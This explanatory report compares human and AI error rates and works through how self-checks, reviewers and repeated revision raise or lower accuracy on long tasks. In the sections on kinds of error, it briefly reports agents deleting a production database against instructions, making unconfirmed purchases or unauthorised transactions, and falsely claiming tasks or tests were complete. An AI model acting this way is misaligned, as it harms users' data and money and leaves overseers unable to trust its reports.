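# Error rates of frontier language models and of people, and how checking reduces mistakes

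## What counts as an error and what counts as a check

Frontier language models are the most capable AI programs that work with text. People use them to write software, draft legal documents and answer medical questions. Both the models and the people who would otherwise do this work make mistakes. An error rate is the share of units of work that are wrong, where a unit may be a single step, an answer or a whole task. Anyone who wants to give a model a job needs to know its error rate, how that compares with a person's, and how much checking can reduce it. Published error rates are hard to compare, mostly because the people who report them count different things.

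### Models, agents and benchmarks

A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. "Frontier" has no sharp boundary, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, uses it for particularly capable general-purpose AI. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that training models to reason this way teaches them to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

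An agent is a system that uses a model to take actions, such as opening files, running programs or sending messages, with little or no human oversight. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Scorers usually compare each result with a reference answer, which they treat as correct but which can be wrong.

The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called the temperature controls this choice. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most likely token. Above zero, it picks at random, with more likely tokens picked more often.

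In practice, answers vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the sum. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. The AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in a 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company kept the order of the arithmetic constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

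Both birthplaces are correct, so answers can vary between runs without being wrong, but variation can also lead to errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, tiny rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of thought and change the model's accuracy. A single test run is therefore one sample of what the model does. Some researchers instead report pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all k attempts at the same task.

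### Kinds of error

An invented fact is a statement with no basis. Bengio and colleagues' examples include legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents and a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. The usual word for this is "hallucination", but writers use it so broadly that two "hallucination rates" may measure very different things. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, uses the word for an invented ID number and also for a false claim that a task is complete. OpenAI's response-level hallucination rate counts every response with at least one factual error.

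A related error is citing a real source for a claim it does not support. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests how well models judge the work of research agents, treats this separately from fabricated evidence. It is harder to spot than fabrication because a reader who only confirms that the source exists will miss it.

Slips are mistakes in calculation or copying, such as a wrong sum, two swapped digits, or a figure from the wrong row of a table. They are probably the easiest errors to compare between people and models, because the right answer is seldom in dispute.

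An omission leaves out something the work needed. *Time to REFLECT* gives the example of an agent that collects relevant evidence but doesn't use it in the final answer. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a classification of agent failures, also includes agents that stop before finishing the task. Every sentence in the output may be true, so a checker who reads only the output, without the sources or the instructions, is unlikely to notice the omission.

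Agents can also take wrong actions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Sometimes an agent acts against its own reasoning, and *Diagnosing with Insights* has a category for such errors.

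The last kind of error is a report that misstates what the agent did. *Agent-Diff* distinguishes claims of actions that do not appear in the log from claims that a task is complete when the evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI counts false reports of completed actions or verification in coding tasks. On tasks it chose to provoke such reports, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. These errors do disproportionate harm because a person who reads that the tests passed may not run them.

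One piece of work can contain several kinds of error. Suppose an agent processes half of a stack of invoices, then reports that it processed them all. That is both an omission and a false report, and a scorer has to decide whether to count one error or two.

### Frequency, severity and the unit

The frequency and severity of errors need separate measures. An assistant that gets the date format wrong in one letter out of 20 has a far higher error rate than one that sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, but most firms would prefer the first. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Rabanser and colleagues object to plain accuracy scores because a harmless formatting error and a deleted file lower the score equally, so they measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how serious the breach is.

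An error rate is also hard to interpret without knowing its unit. For example, if an analyst writes ten reports with 50 figures each, and four of the reports contain a total of five wrong figures, the error rate is 1% per figure (5 of 500) and 40% per report (4 of 10). If all five wrong figures were in one report, the rate per figure would still be 1%, but the rate per report would be 10%.

The choice of unit also affects how large an improvement looks in company announcements. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* compared GPT-5.4 with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.4's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The figures can differ because a response that goes from three false claims to two has fewer false claims but still counts as containing an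 error.

No fixed factor converts the share of claims that are incorrect into the share of responses that contain a major error. OpenAI's August 2025 chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, reports both rates for several models. For the reasoning model o3, 12.7% of claims were incorrect and 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For its successor, GPT-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The average o3 response had 7.7 correct claims, which implies roughly one incorrect claim per response. Yet 78% of o3's responses had no major error, so the incorrect claims must have been mostly minor or concentrated in a minority of responses. The chart doesn't show which.

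For longer work, the most important units for measuring accuracy are the step and the task. Step accuracy is the share of steps within a task done correctly, and task accuracy is the share of whole tasks finished correctly. A long task has many steps that can go wrong, so task accuracy can be low even when step accuracy is high.

An error rate also depends on which cases are counted. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra into simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions and recorded unintended outcomes. Without added instructions on when to ask for approval, the overall rate was 3.4%, but the rate of unauthorised transactions was 6.8%. The rate for one type of outcome can exceed the overall rate only if the two have different denominators; presumably OpenAI counted transactions only over tasks in which one could go wrong. The company warns that its factuality test, which draws on conversations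 that users had flagged for errors, gives much higher rates than ordinary use would. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the system card does not give the number of items in its internal hallucination test. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a difference between two models is due to chance.

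### Four kinds of check

In a self-check, a user or a program asks the model to verify or revise its own work. A reviewer model is a different model, or a separate copy of the same one, that looks for errors in work it did not write. A human reviewer does the same. "Human in the loop" describes a stricter arrangement, in which a person reviews and approves an agent's actions before the agent carries them out.

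A mechanical check is a program with fixed rules, such as a software test or a proof checker, which confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) uses a simple one. Its agents move objects between bins, and a script reads the log and marks an error whenever an agent tries to use a bin it cannot reach. The script always gives the same log the same labels, which human annotators and model judges do not always do, but it finds only the errors its rules describe. The researchers also inspected a sample by hand to confirm that the script's labels matched what had happened.

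Any of these can be part of a review loop, a cycle of producing, checking and revising work until a stopping rule is met. Adding checkers helps less when their errors are correlated, meaning that they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would predict. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same base model may fail together, and the same concern applies to a model that reviews its own output.

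Four rates describe how well a check works. The first two examples below use the ten reports again, and the last two use a model that revises 100 answers, 80 of which were initially right.

| Rate | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | The share of real errors that a check finds | A reviewer finds four of the five wrong figures: 80% |
| False alarm rate | The share of correct items that a check flags as wrong | The reviewer also flags five of the 495 correct figures: about 1% |
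| Repair rate | The share of wrong answers that a revision makes right | The model corrects eight of its 20 wrong answers: 40% |
| Damage rate | The share of right answers that a revision makes wrong | The model spoils four of its 80 right answers: 5% |

When correct figures far outnumber wrong ones, most of a reviewer's flags can be mistaken even if the false alarm rate is low. In the example, five of the reviewer's nine flags were mistaken for this reason. Whether a revision helps also depends on how many answers were right at the start. The revision in the table raises the score from 80 to 84 out of 100, but the same repair and damage rates would have lowered a starting score of 95 to about 92.

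### Kinds of evidence

Research on human error measures how often people make mistakes at defined tasks, such as entering data, and how many of those mistakes checkers find. The results show roughly how far human work falls short of an error-free standard, but they cannot show how a model would do on the same task.

Probability theory lets us calculate what follows from a given error rate, such as how often a 100-step task will succeed or how much a second check should help. The results are certain if the assumptions hold. Measurements are needed to establish whether they do, and especially whether errors are independent of one another.

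Much of that measurement comes from controlled experiments, in which researchers can run the same tasks with and without a check and attribute the difference to the check. They can also compare a model with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks. Or they can estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate such as 50%. Experiments establish results only for the tasks, models and people in them, and test tasks tend to be tidier than real ones.

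Court rulings, bug reports and medical incident files show that an error can happen in the untidy conditions of real use, and often what harm it did. They seldom yield a rate, because people record the errors they notice and rarely count the work that went well. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a database against instructions. To work out how often agents do this, one would also need to know how many database jobs ended without incident and how many smaller losses nobody reported.

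## How often people make mistakes and how many their checkers catch

Raymond Panko, a spreadsheet researcher at the University of Hawaii, has collected many studies of the errors people make when typing, calculating, programming and proofreading. The error rates he reports depend mostly on how much thought an act needs. In *Thinking is Bad* (2008), he puts the rate for mechanical acts, such as typing a word or pointing to a spreadsheet cell, at 0.2% to 0.5% per act. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), he gives a rate of 1% to 5% for simple acts that need some thought, such as doing a calculation or writing a line of code.

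The programming figures come from code inspections, in which colleagues read a new program line by line and record the faults they find. Panko lists four sets of industrial inspections, around 10,000 in total. The lowest fault rate, 1.9% of lines, comes from more than 6,000 inspections published in 1993, and the highest, 3.7%, comes from 2.5 million lines of code at AT&T. The true rates were probably higher, because inspectors miss many faults.

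### Why small error rates leave most spreadsheets wrong

For *Hitting the Wall* (1996), Panko asked 72 business students to build a spreadsheet that priced a garden-sized wall. He kept the task easy, and the model solution had only 25 cells. The students made 30 errors, or 1.7% of cells, yet 27 of the 72 spreadsheets (38%) were wrong. If every cell had an independent 1.7% chance of being wrong, about 35% of 25-cell spreadsheets would have at least one error (1 − 0.983²⁵), which is close to the observed 38%.

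The same calculation gives a much higher chance of error for larger spreadsheets. With an error rate of 2% per formula, a spreadsheet with 100 separate formulas has an 87% chance of containing an error. People have poor intuitions about this, and Panko apparently did too. His 1996 paper puts the chance of an error "very close to 100%" for a 1% error rate and a chain of ten or twenty cells, but the equation printed just above that sentence gives 10% to 18%.

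*Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) pooled the laboratory experiments available at the time. About 1,000 people had built 1,170 spreadsheets from word problems with known solutions, so the researchers could find every error. There were errors in 51% of the spreadsheets, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

Spreadsheets at work are often far larger, and thorough audits find errors in nearly all of them. In Panko's 2016 tally of 85 spreadsheets, each inspected for several days, 94% had errors. Most of the inspectors were commercial auditors, whose clients may not be typical. An earlier audit of 273 spreadsheets found errors in 11%, but it counted only errors large enough to change a tax bill.

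### Students, experts and slips nobody counts

Many of the people in these experiments were students, and professionals might do better. One experiment gave the wall problem to undergraduates, MBA students with little spreadsheet experience, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. In these groups, 35%, 35% and 24% of the spreadsheets were wrong, respectively, and Panko reports no significant difference in error rates. But the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage. The industrial code inspections are better evidence that professionals also make errors in a few percent of lines.

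A bigger problem for comparisons with AI is that people correct many slips before anyone counts them. Two of the pooled experiments recorded errors before the developers could fix them, and found errors in 21% and 9.3% of formula cells, even though the developers were experienced. Most of the other experiments looked at finished spreadsheets and found errors in 1% to 6% of cells. The tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much people correct. In 1984, Carl Martin Allwood studied students as they solved mathematical problems. According to Panko, the students fixed many errors along the way, and some of their most useful checks were routine ones they made without suspecting a mistake.

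A published human error rate may therefore describe either first attempts or finished work, and one rate can be several times the other. Comparing a person's finished spreadsheet with a model's first draft would unfairly favor the person.

People are also poor judges of how many errors remain. In one experiment, the median developer estimated a 10% chance of having made an error, but 86% of the developers had made one. When the experimenters later told the class that only 14% had made no errors, well over half raised their hands to say they were in that group.

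Another limitation is that much of the data is old. Three of the four code collections date from 1986 to 1994, and most of the spreadsheet experiments date from before 2001. Today's editing software flags many typing slips as they happen, so fewer probably survive. It is less clear that software has much reduced wrong formulas and forgotten costs, which made up all 30 errors in the wall experiment.

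### Estimates for work under pressure

Engineers who assess the safety of a nuclear plant need error probabilities for tasks on which nobody has counted the errors, such as closing the right valve during an emergency. They estimate these probabilities with a family of methods called human reliability analysis. An analyst starts with a nominal probability for the type of task and raises it if working conditions are bad.

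One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which the British specialist J. C. Williams introduced in 1985. Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues (2021), in *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART*, reproduce its values. These are some of them:

| Type of task | Nominal error rate per task |
|---|---|
| Completely familiar and highly practised, done by motivated experts with time to correct errors | 0.04% |
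| Restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% |
| Routine, rapid and highly practised, needing little skill | 2% |
| Fairly simple, but done rapidly or with scant attention | 9% |
| Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 16% |
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% |

HEART also has 38 multipliers for conditions that make errors more likely. Unfamiliarity with a rare or novel situation can multiply the error rate by up to 17, and a shortage of time to find and correct errors by up to 11. Inexperience and a lack of independent checking can each multiply it by up to 3.

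These are worst cases, so the analyst judges what proportion of each effect applies. The factor for each effect is 1 + proportion × (multiplier − 1). Suppose a routine task has a nominal error rate of 2%, and the analyst judges that a fifth of the effect of time shortage and half of the effect of inexperience apply. The factors are 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 and 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the estimated error rate is 2% × 3 × 2 = 12%.

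The methods use different multipliers for stress. HEART originally gave high emotional stress a multiplier of only 1.3. THERP, an older method that treats a task as a series of small actions, distinguishes between kinds of work. Its multipliers for moderately high stress, as reproduced by Panko, are 2 for experienced people who follow a step-by-step procedure and 5 for experienced people who must diagnose a problem and make decisions. Both multipliers double for novices. Very low stress also doubles the error rate, presumably because bored people stop paying attention.

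A third method, SPAR-H, starts from an error rate of 1% for diagnosing a problem and 0.1% for carrying out an action, then multiplies it to account for bad conditions. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), from a course for the US nuclear regulator, lists multipliers including 5 for extreme stress, 10 for barely adequate time and 10 for little experience. Multiplying all three would give a diagnosis an impossible error rate of 500%, so SPAR-H applies a correction when three or more conditions are bad, which lowers the rate in this example to 83%.

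These numbers look more exact than they are. According to a NASA comparison of four leading methods, three, including THERP and SPAR-H, rely wholly or partly on expert judgement. In a draft report from the US nuclear regulator, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra warn that many conventional methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions.

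Bell and Williams (2016) checked Williams's own method in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*. They searched about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources and found 180 papers with usable error data. They kept 32 of the 38 multipliers, in some cases only because they found nothing new to contradict them. They raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 and added one of up to 4 for distraction.

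*Estimating the impact of label design* cites a test in which Barry Kirwan and colleagues compared estimates from HEART, THERP and a third method with known error rates. The estimates correlated with the true rates, and on average 72% were within a factor of ten of them. If a method estimates 2%, the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 8%. The methods are more useful for judging which conditions are dangerous than for setting a human baseline that a model has to beat.

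### How many errors a human checker finds

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Someone who writes 97% of formulas correctly may miss half of the wrong ones in a colleague's spreadsheet.

Checking one's own work seems especially hard. In the wall experiment, Panko gave most of the students their spreadsheets back, taught them for 20 minutes how to look for errors, and asked them to debug their work without telling them whether it was wrong. Of the 19 students in this phase whose spreadsheets were wrong, only three fixed them, a repair rate of 16%. No student with a correct spreadsheet changed anything, so the damage rate was zero.

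Students did better with errors that someone else had made. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet, had 60 students inspect it, and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, the students caught an average of 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in 20 groups of three, which caught 83%. The groups only pooled the errors their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Combining three students' separate lists would probably have given the same result.

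The two experiments do not prove that people are worse at checking their own work. The students had already missed the errors left in their own spreadsheets once, and they had to fix them as well as find them. Still, 16% is low for such a small spreadsheet.

Catch rates also vary with the type of error. By Panko's rough figures, people checking spreadsheets catch 85% to 99% of typing and pointing slips, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas and almost none of the errors in the overall model, such as a missing cost. Proofreaders similarly find 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word ("ther" for "there"), but only about 70% of those that produce a different real word ("love" for "live"). In both cases, checkers miss more errors when noticing them requires knowing what the author meant.

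*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment in which qualified accountants found slightly more spreadsheet errors than MBA students did. Experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones, but they finished faster.

Panko summarizes the share of software errors that one inspector finds as 40% to 60% in his 2008 paper, but as 20% to 40% in his 2016 paper. In one experiment he cites, individuals caught 23% of the planted errors, near the bottom of the 2016 range, while teams of three averaged 44% and the best team found 63%. The catch rate surely depends on the program's size and difficulty, so a single figure for "a human reviewer" would be misleading.

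Programmers compensate for this by checking repeatedly. Panko cites data showing that several rounds of testing reduce the share of faulty lines of code from 2–5% to 0.1–0.3%. If every round removed 70% of the remaining errors, this would take two or three rounds. By Panko's figures, programmers spend 25–40% of their development time on testing, whereas people who build spreadsheets at work rarely test them at all.

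### Double checks in hospitals

Hospitals have used double checks for decades, usually by having two nurses verify a medicine before one of them gives it. Estimates of how many medication errors there are to catch vary widely. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* cites a review of 24 articles from 12 countries that put the prevalence of medication errors in emergency departments at 22.6%. In an older comparison, described in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nurses who checked alone made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines given, or about 0.3%. This 75-fold difference must mostly reflect what the researchers counted as an error, which unit of measurement they used and how hard they looked, rather than how hectic emergency departments are.

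In that older comparison, double-checking lowered the error rate from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines, a 29% reduction. A second person who caught 63% of errors would have lowered it much more. Nurses had to double-check about 1,160 medicines to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* also reports that double-checking was linked to a 30% lower risk of missed doses.

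Reviews of the wider evidence are less encouraging. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review of ways to reduce medication errors, cites an earlier review by Koyama and colleagues for the conclusion that double-checking, as nurses actually do it, is not effective. The intensive care study cites a systematic review for the weaker conclusion that there is not enough evidence to tell whether it works. The weaker conclusion is safer because most of the comparisons did not establish whether the second nurse had checked independently.

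When a second nurse double-checks medication, the check is usually probably not independent. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) summarises a 2021 study by Westbrook and colleagues, in which nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90% of the time but made independent checks in only 1% of cases. Where double-checking was mandatory, the researchers found no significant link between it and medication errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* calls the usual alternative a "primed" check, in which the second nurse already knows what answer to expect. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and having no colleague free among the reasons nurses skip or shorten the procedure.

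Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, reviewed checking at a British nuclear site and found that two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Some staff assumed that someone else would spot any error, and people who checked a superior's work sometimes kept their doubts to themselves.

### When separate workers make the same mistake

People working separately can still make the same errors. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a popular idea for making software safer, which was to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most of the versions agree on. This works well only if the versions seldom fail on the same input. They had students at two universities write 27 versions from one specification, then ran them all on a million inputs. Most versions almost never failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs,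 about ten times as many as would be expected if the failures were independent.

Panko's experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. If his 60 inspectors had missed errors independently, groups of three would have caught about 95% of them (1 − 0.37³), but they caught 83%. Some errors were hard for everyone. In the wall experiment, 11 of the 30 errors came from students forgetting that each crew had two people, a detail Panko had placed in a wordy part of the instructions. Having a second student rebuild the spreadsheet would have been a weak check against that error, since 15% of the class made it.

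Human reliability analysts allow for this by assuming that a checker is more likely to fail once someone else has failed. In the SPAR-H worksheets that Kelly and Boring reproduce, the analyst rates the dependence between two people by asking whether they belong to the same crew, work close together in time and place, and have any new information. If a checker working independently would fail with probability P, the worksheet gives these probabilities of failure after an earlier failure:

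| Dependence | Formula | Result if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19P) / 20 | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6P) / 7 | 15% |
| High | (1 + P) / 2 | 50.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

The formulas are cautious conventions, not measured catch rates, but they imply that extra checkers soon add little. SPAR-H treats the third failure in a series as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones and the fourth as at least highly dependent. A checker who would miss 1% of errors when working alone therefore has at best about an even chance of catching an error that three people have already let through.

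## What probability theory says about long tasks and repeated checks

Panko's students got more than 98% of their spreadsheet cells right, but 38% of their spreadsheets were wrong. Small error rates add up in the same way when an AI agent works through a long series of steps. Less obviously, the arithmetic also implies that a check that improves mediocre work can make good work worse, and that a second reviewer can undo the benefit of the first.

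### From steps to tasks

Suppose a task has t steps, a worker gets each one right with probability p regardless of what happened earlier, and nobody corrects mistakes, so one wrong step makes the whole task fail. The chance of getting the first two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all of them right is p^t. With a step accuracy of 99%, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

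The success rate p^t falls to s when t = ln(s) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy of each step and t is the number of steps. At a step accuracy of 99%, success falls to 80% at about 22 steps and to 50% at about 69. At 99.9%, it falls to those rates at about 223 and 693 steps.

For small error rates, the 50% length (the number of steps a worker can complete without error half the time) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks tiny on such a test, but it lets a model do tasks ten times as long. To finish a 1,000-step task 99% of the time, a worker must make no more than about one error in 100,000 steps.

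### The half-life of an agent

Few real tasks divide into equal steps. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, instead measured a task's length by how long it would take a person. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and related fields. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard rate, in each minute of a task's length.

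If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could therefore complete only tasks of about nine minutes or less with 99% reliability.

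The half-life model fitted METR's data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. But METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that language models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. The agents therefore failed more often on short tasks than the half-life model predicts.

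Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in a paper called *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

The change makes a large difference far from the 50% horizon. If T is the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve gives a success rate of 0.5^((t/T)^k) on a task of length t. For the agent with a ten-hour horizon, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on a 40-hour task from 6% to 20%, but cuts the 99% horizon from nine minutes to about 30 seconds. The curve that METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons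 are very uncertain, which is a problem because much useful work needs at least 99% reliability.

The hazard may also appear to fall only because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on the hard ones and 1,000 minutes on the easy ones. It would complete 75% of 10-minute tasks and 47% of 100-minute tasks. The hazard is constant within every task, but an analyst might conclude that it falls as the agent works, because a single constant hazard that gave 75% at 10 minutes would give only about 5% at 100 minutes. The success rate at 100 minutes is higher than that because of the easy tasks, which make up nearly all of the long tasks that the agent completes. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that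 even when curves like METR's have the gentle slope that suggests a falling hazard, they cannot rule out a constant or even a rising one.

Zhao's solution is to run the agent on each task more than once. Two runs give the agent twice as much time to fail, so if the hazard is constant, the chance that both succeed (pass^2) should equal the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. This holds for any mixture of hard and easy tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. If the hazard fell as a task went on, pass^2 would match the single-run success rate on tasks more than twice as long.

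When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. Even a clear rising hazard might mean either that the agent becomes more error-prone as it works or that longer tasks are harder in ways that human time doesn't capture.

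### Do errors have to accumulate?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of today's language models, applies the same formula to single tokens. In an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argues that every token has some chance of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers. If these errors are independent, which LeCun calls "a very strong assumption", the chance of a reasonable answer falls exponentially as the text gets longer.

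Taken literally, the argument predicts far more failure than people see. If 1% of tokens were fatal errors, a model would write 1,000 tokens (roughly two pages) without one only 0.004% of the time. Frontier models routinely write longer texts that make sense, so either fatal errors are very rare or most errors are not fatal.

One reason is that most questions can be answered correctly in many different wordings. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives a formal version of LeCun's argument, which it calls the "snowballing errors" criticism. This version assumes that only one response is correct, so any other wording counts as a failure.

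Another reason is that some tokens matter much more than others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues cite evidence in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and argue that errors elsewhere become rare as the text goes on. If 90 of 1,000 tokens each have a 1% error rate and the rest are always correct, the success rate is 40%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 had a 1% error rate. But success would still fall exponentially if the number of important tokens grew in proportion to the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it grows more slowly, but acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the parts of their model on one benchmark.

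The most important reply is that agents notice and correct their mistakes. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs and found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 agent at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

Repair can change the shape of the curve as well as its steepness. Suppose an agent is working on a program, and each step has a 1% chance of breaking it. While the program is broken, each further step has a 20% chance of fixing it. In the long run, breakages and fixes must balance, so if w is the chance that the program works at a given moment, then w × 1% = (1 − w) × 20%, which makes w about 95%. The success rate levels off there as the task gets longer. Without repair, it would be 37% after 100 steps and almost zero after 1,000.

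This calculation holds only if the agent can notice and undo its mistakes. It can fix a broken program but may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong account. Sinha and colleagues also found that some models become more error-prone after making mistakes.

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) reasonably concludes that LeCun's algebra is correct and that the open question is whether errors in real systems are independent and impossible to recover from. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) provides some evidence. It compared three possible curves across 36 combinations of model and task, and the p^t curve fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply.

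That result favours exponential decay on those tasks, but it does not show that the agents never corrected themselves. If an agent immediately repairs a fixed share of its errors, its success rate still follows p^t, with a higher p.

### Adding a check to every step

The earlier task had 100 steps and a step accuracy of 99%. If a checker examines every step before the next one begins and fixes 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the task's success rate rises from 37% to 82% (0.998^100).

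Real checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose this one flags 5% of correct steps, and the worker spoils a tenth of those while reworking them. This adds errors at a rate of 99% × 5% × 10%, or about 0.5% per step. Together with the 0.2% that the checker misses, the total is about 0.7%, and the success rate falls to 50%. The check still helps, but false alarms remove most of the gain.

In 1,000 steps, the checker flags on average 8 of the 10 errors and about 50 of the 990 correct steps, so only 14% of its flags mark real errors. People who see six false alarms for every real error may start to ignore the flags, which would lower the repair rate as well.

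With a more accurate worker, the same check does harm:

| Success rate over 100 steps | Step accuracy 99% | Step accuracy 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 37% | 90% |
| Check that repairs 80% of errors | 82% | 98% |
| Same check, with false alarms and spoiled rework | 50% | 59% |

At 99.9% accuracy, there are so few errors to fix that false alarms do many times more harm than the fixes do good. A checker that helped last year's model could therefore introduce more errors than it removes when used with a newer, more accurate one.

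### When revision helps

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let a be the initial accuracy, the share of answers that are right before revision. Revision fixes a share of all answers equal to (1 − a) × the repair rate, and spoils a share equal to a × the damage rate. It raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × repair rate > a × damage rate.

For revision to raise accuracy, the repair rate must be more than a / (1 − a) times the damage rate, where a is the initial accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that this factor rises from 3 at an initial accuracy of 75% to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, lowers accuracy even if revision fixes every wrong answer.

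A high damage rate does much less harm when most answers start out wrong. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small model that turned 19% of its right answers to maths problems into wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by 25.5 percentage points, because only 17% of its answers had been right at the start.

The rule also gives a break-even accuracy, above which revision does more harm than good:

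break-even accuracy = repair rate / (repair rate + damage rate).

With the repair rate of 40% and damage rate of 5% from the first section's example, the break-even accuracy is 89%, so that revision raised a score of 80% but would have lowered one of 95%. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) describes a similar correction procedure that would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. Those figures imply a repair rate of about 44%, a damage rate of about 7% and a break-even accuracy of 87%.

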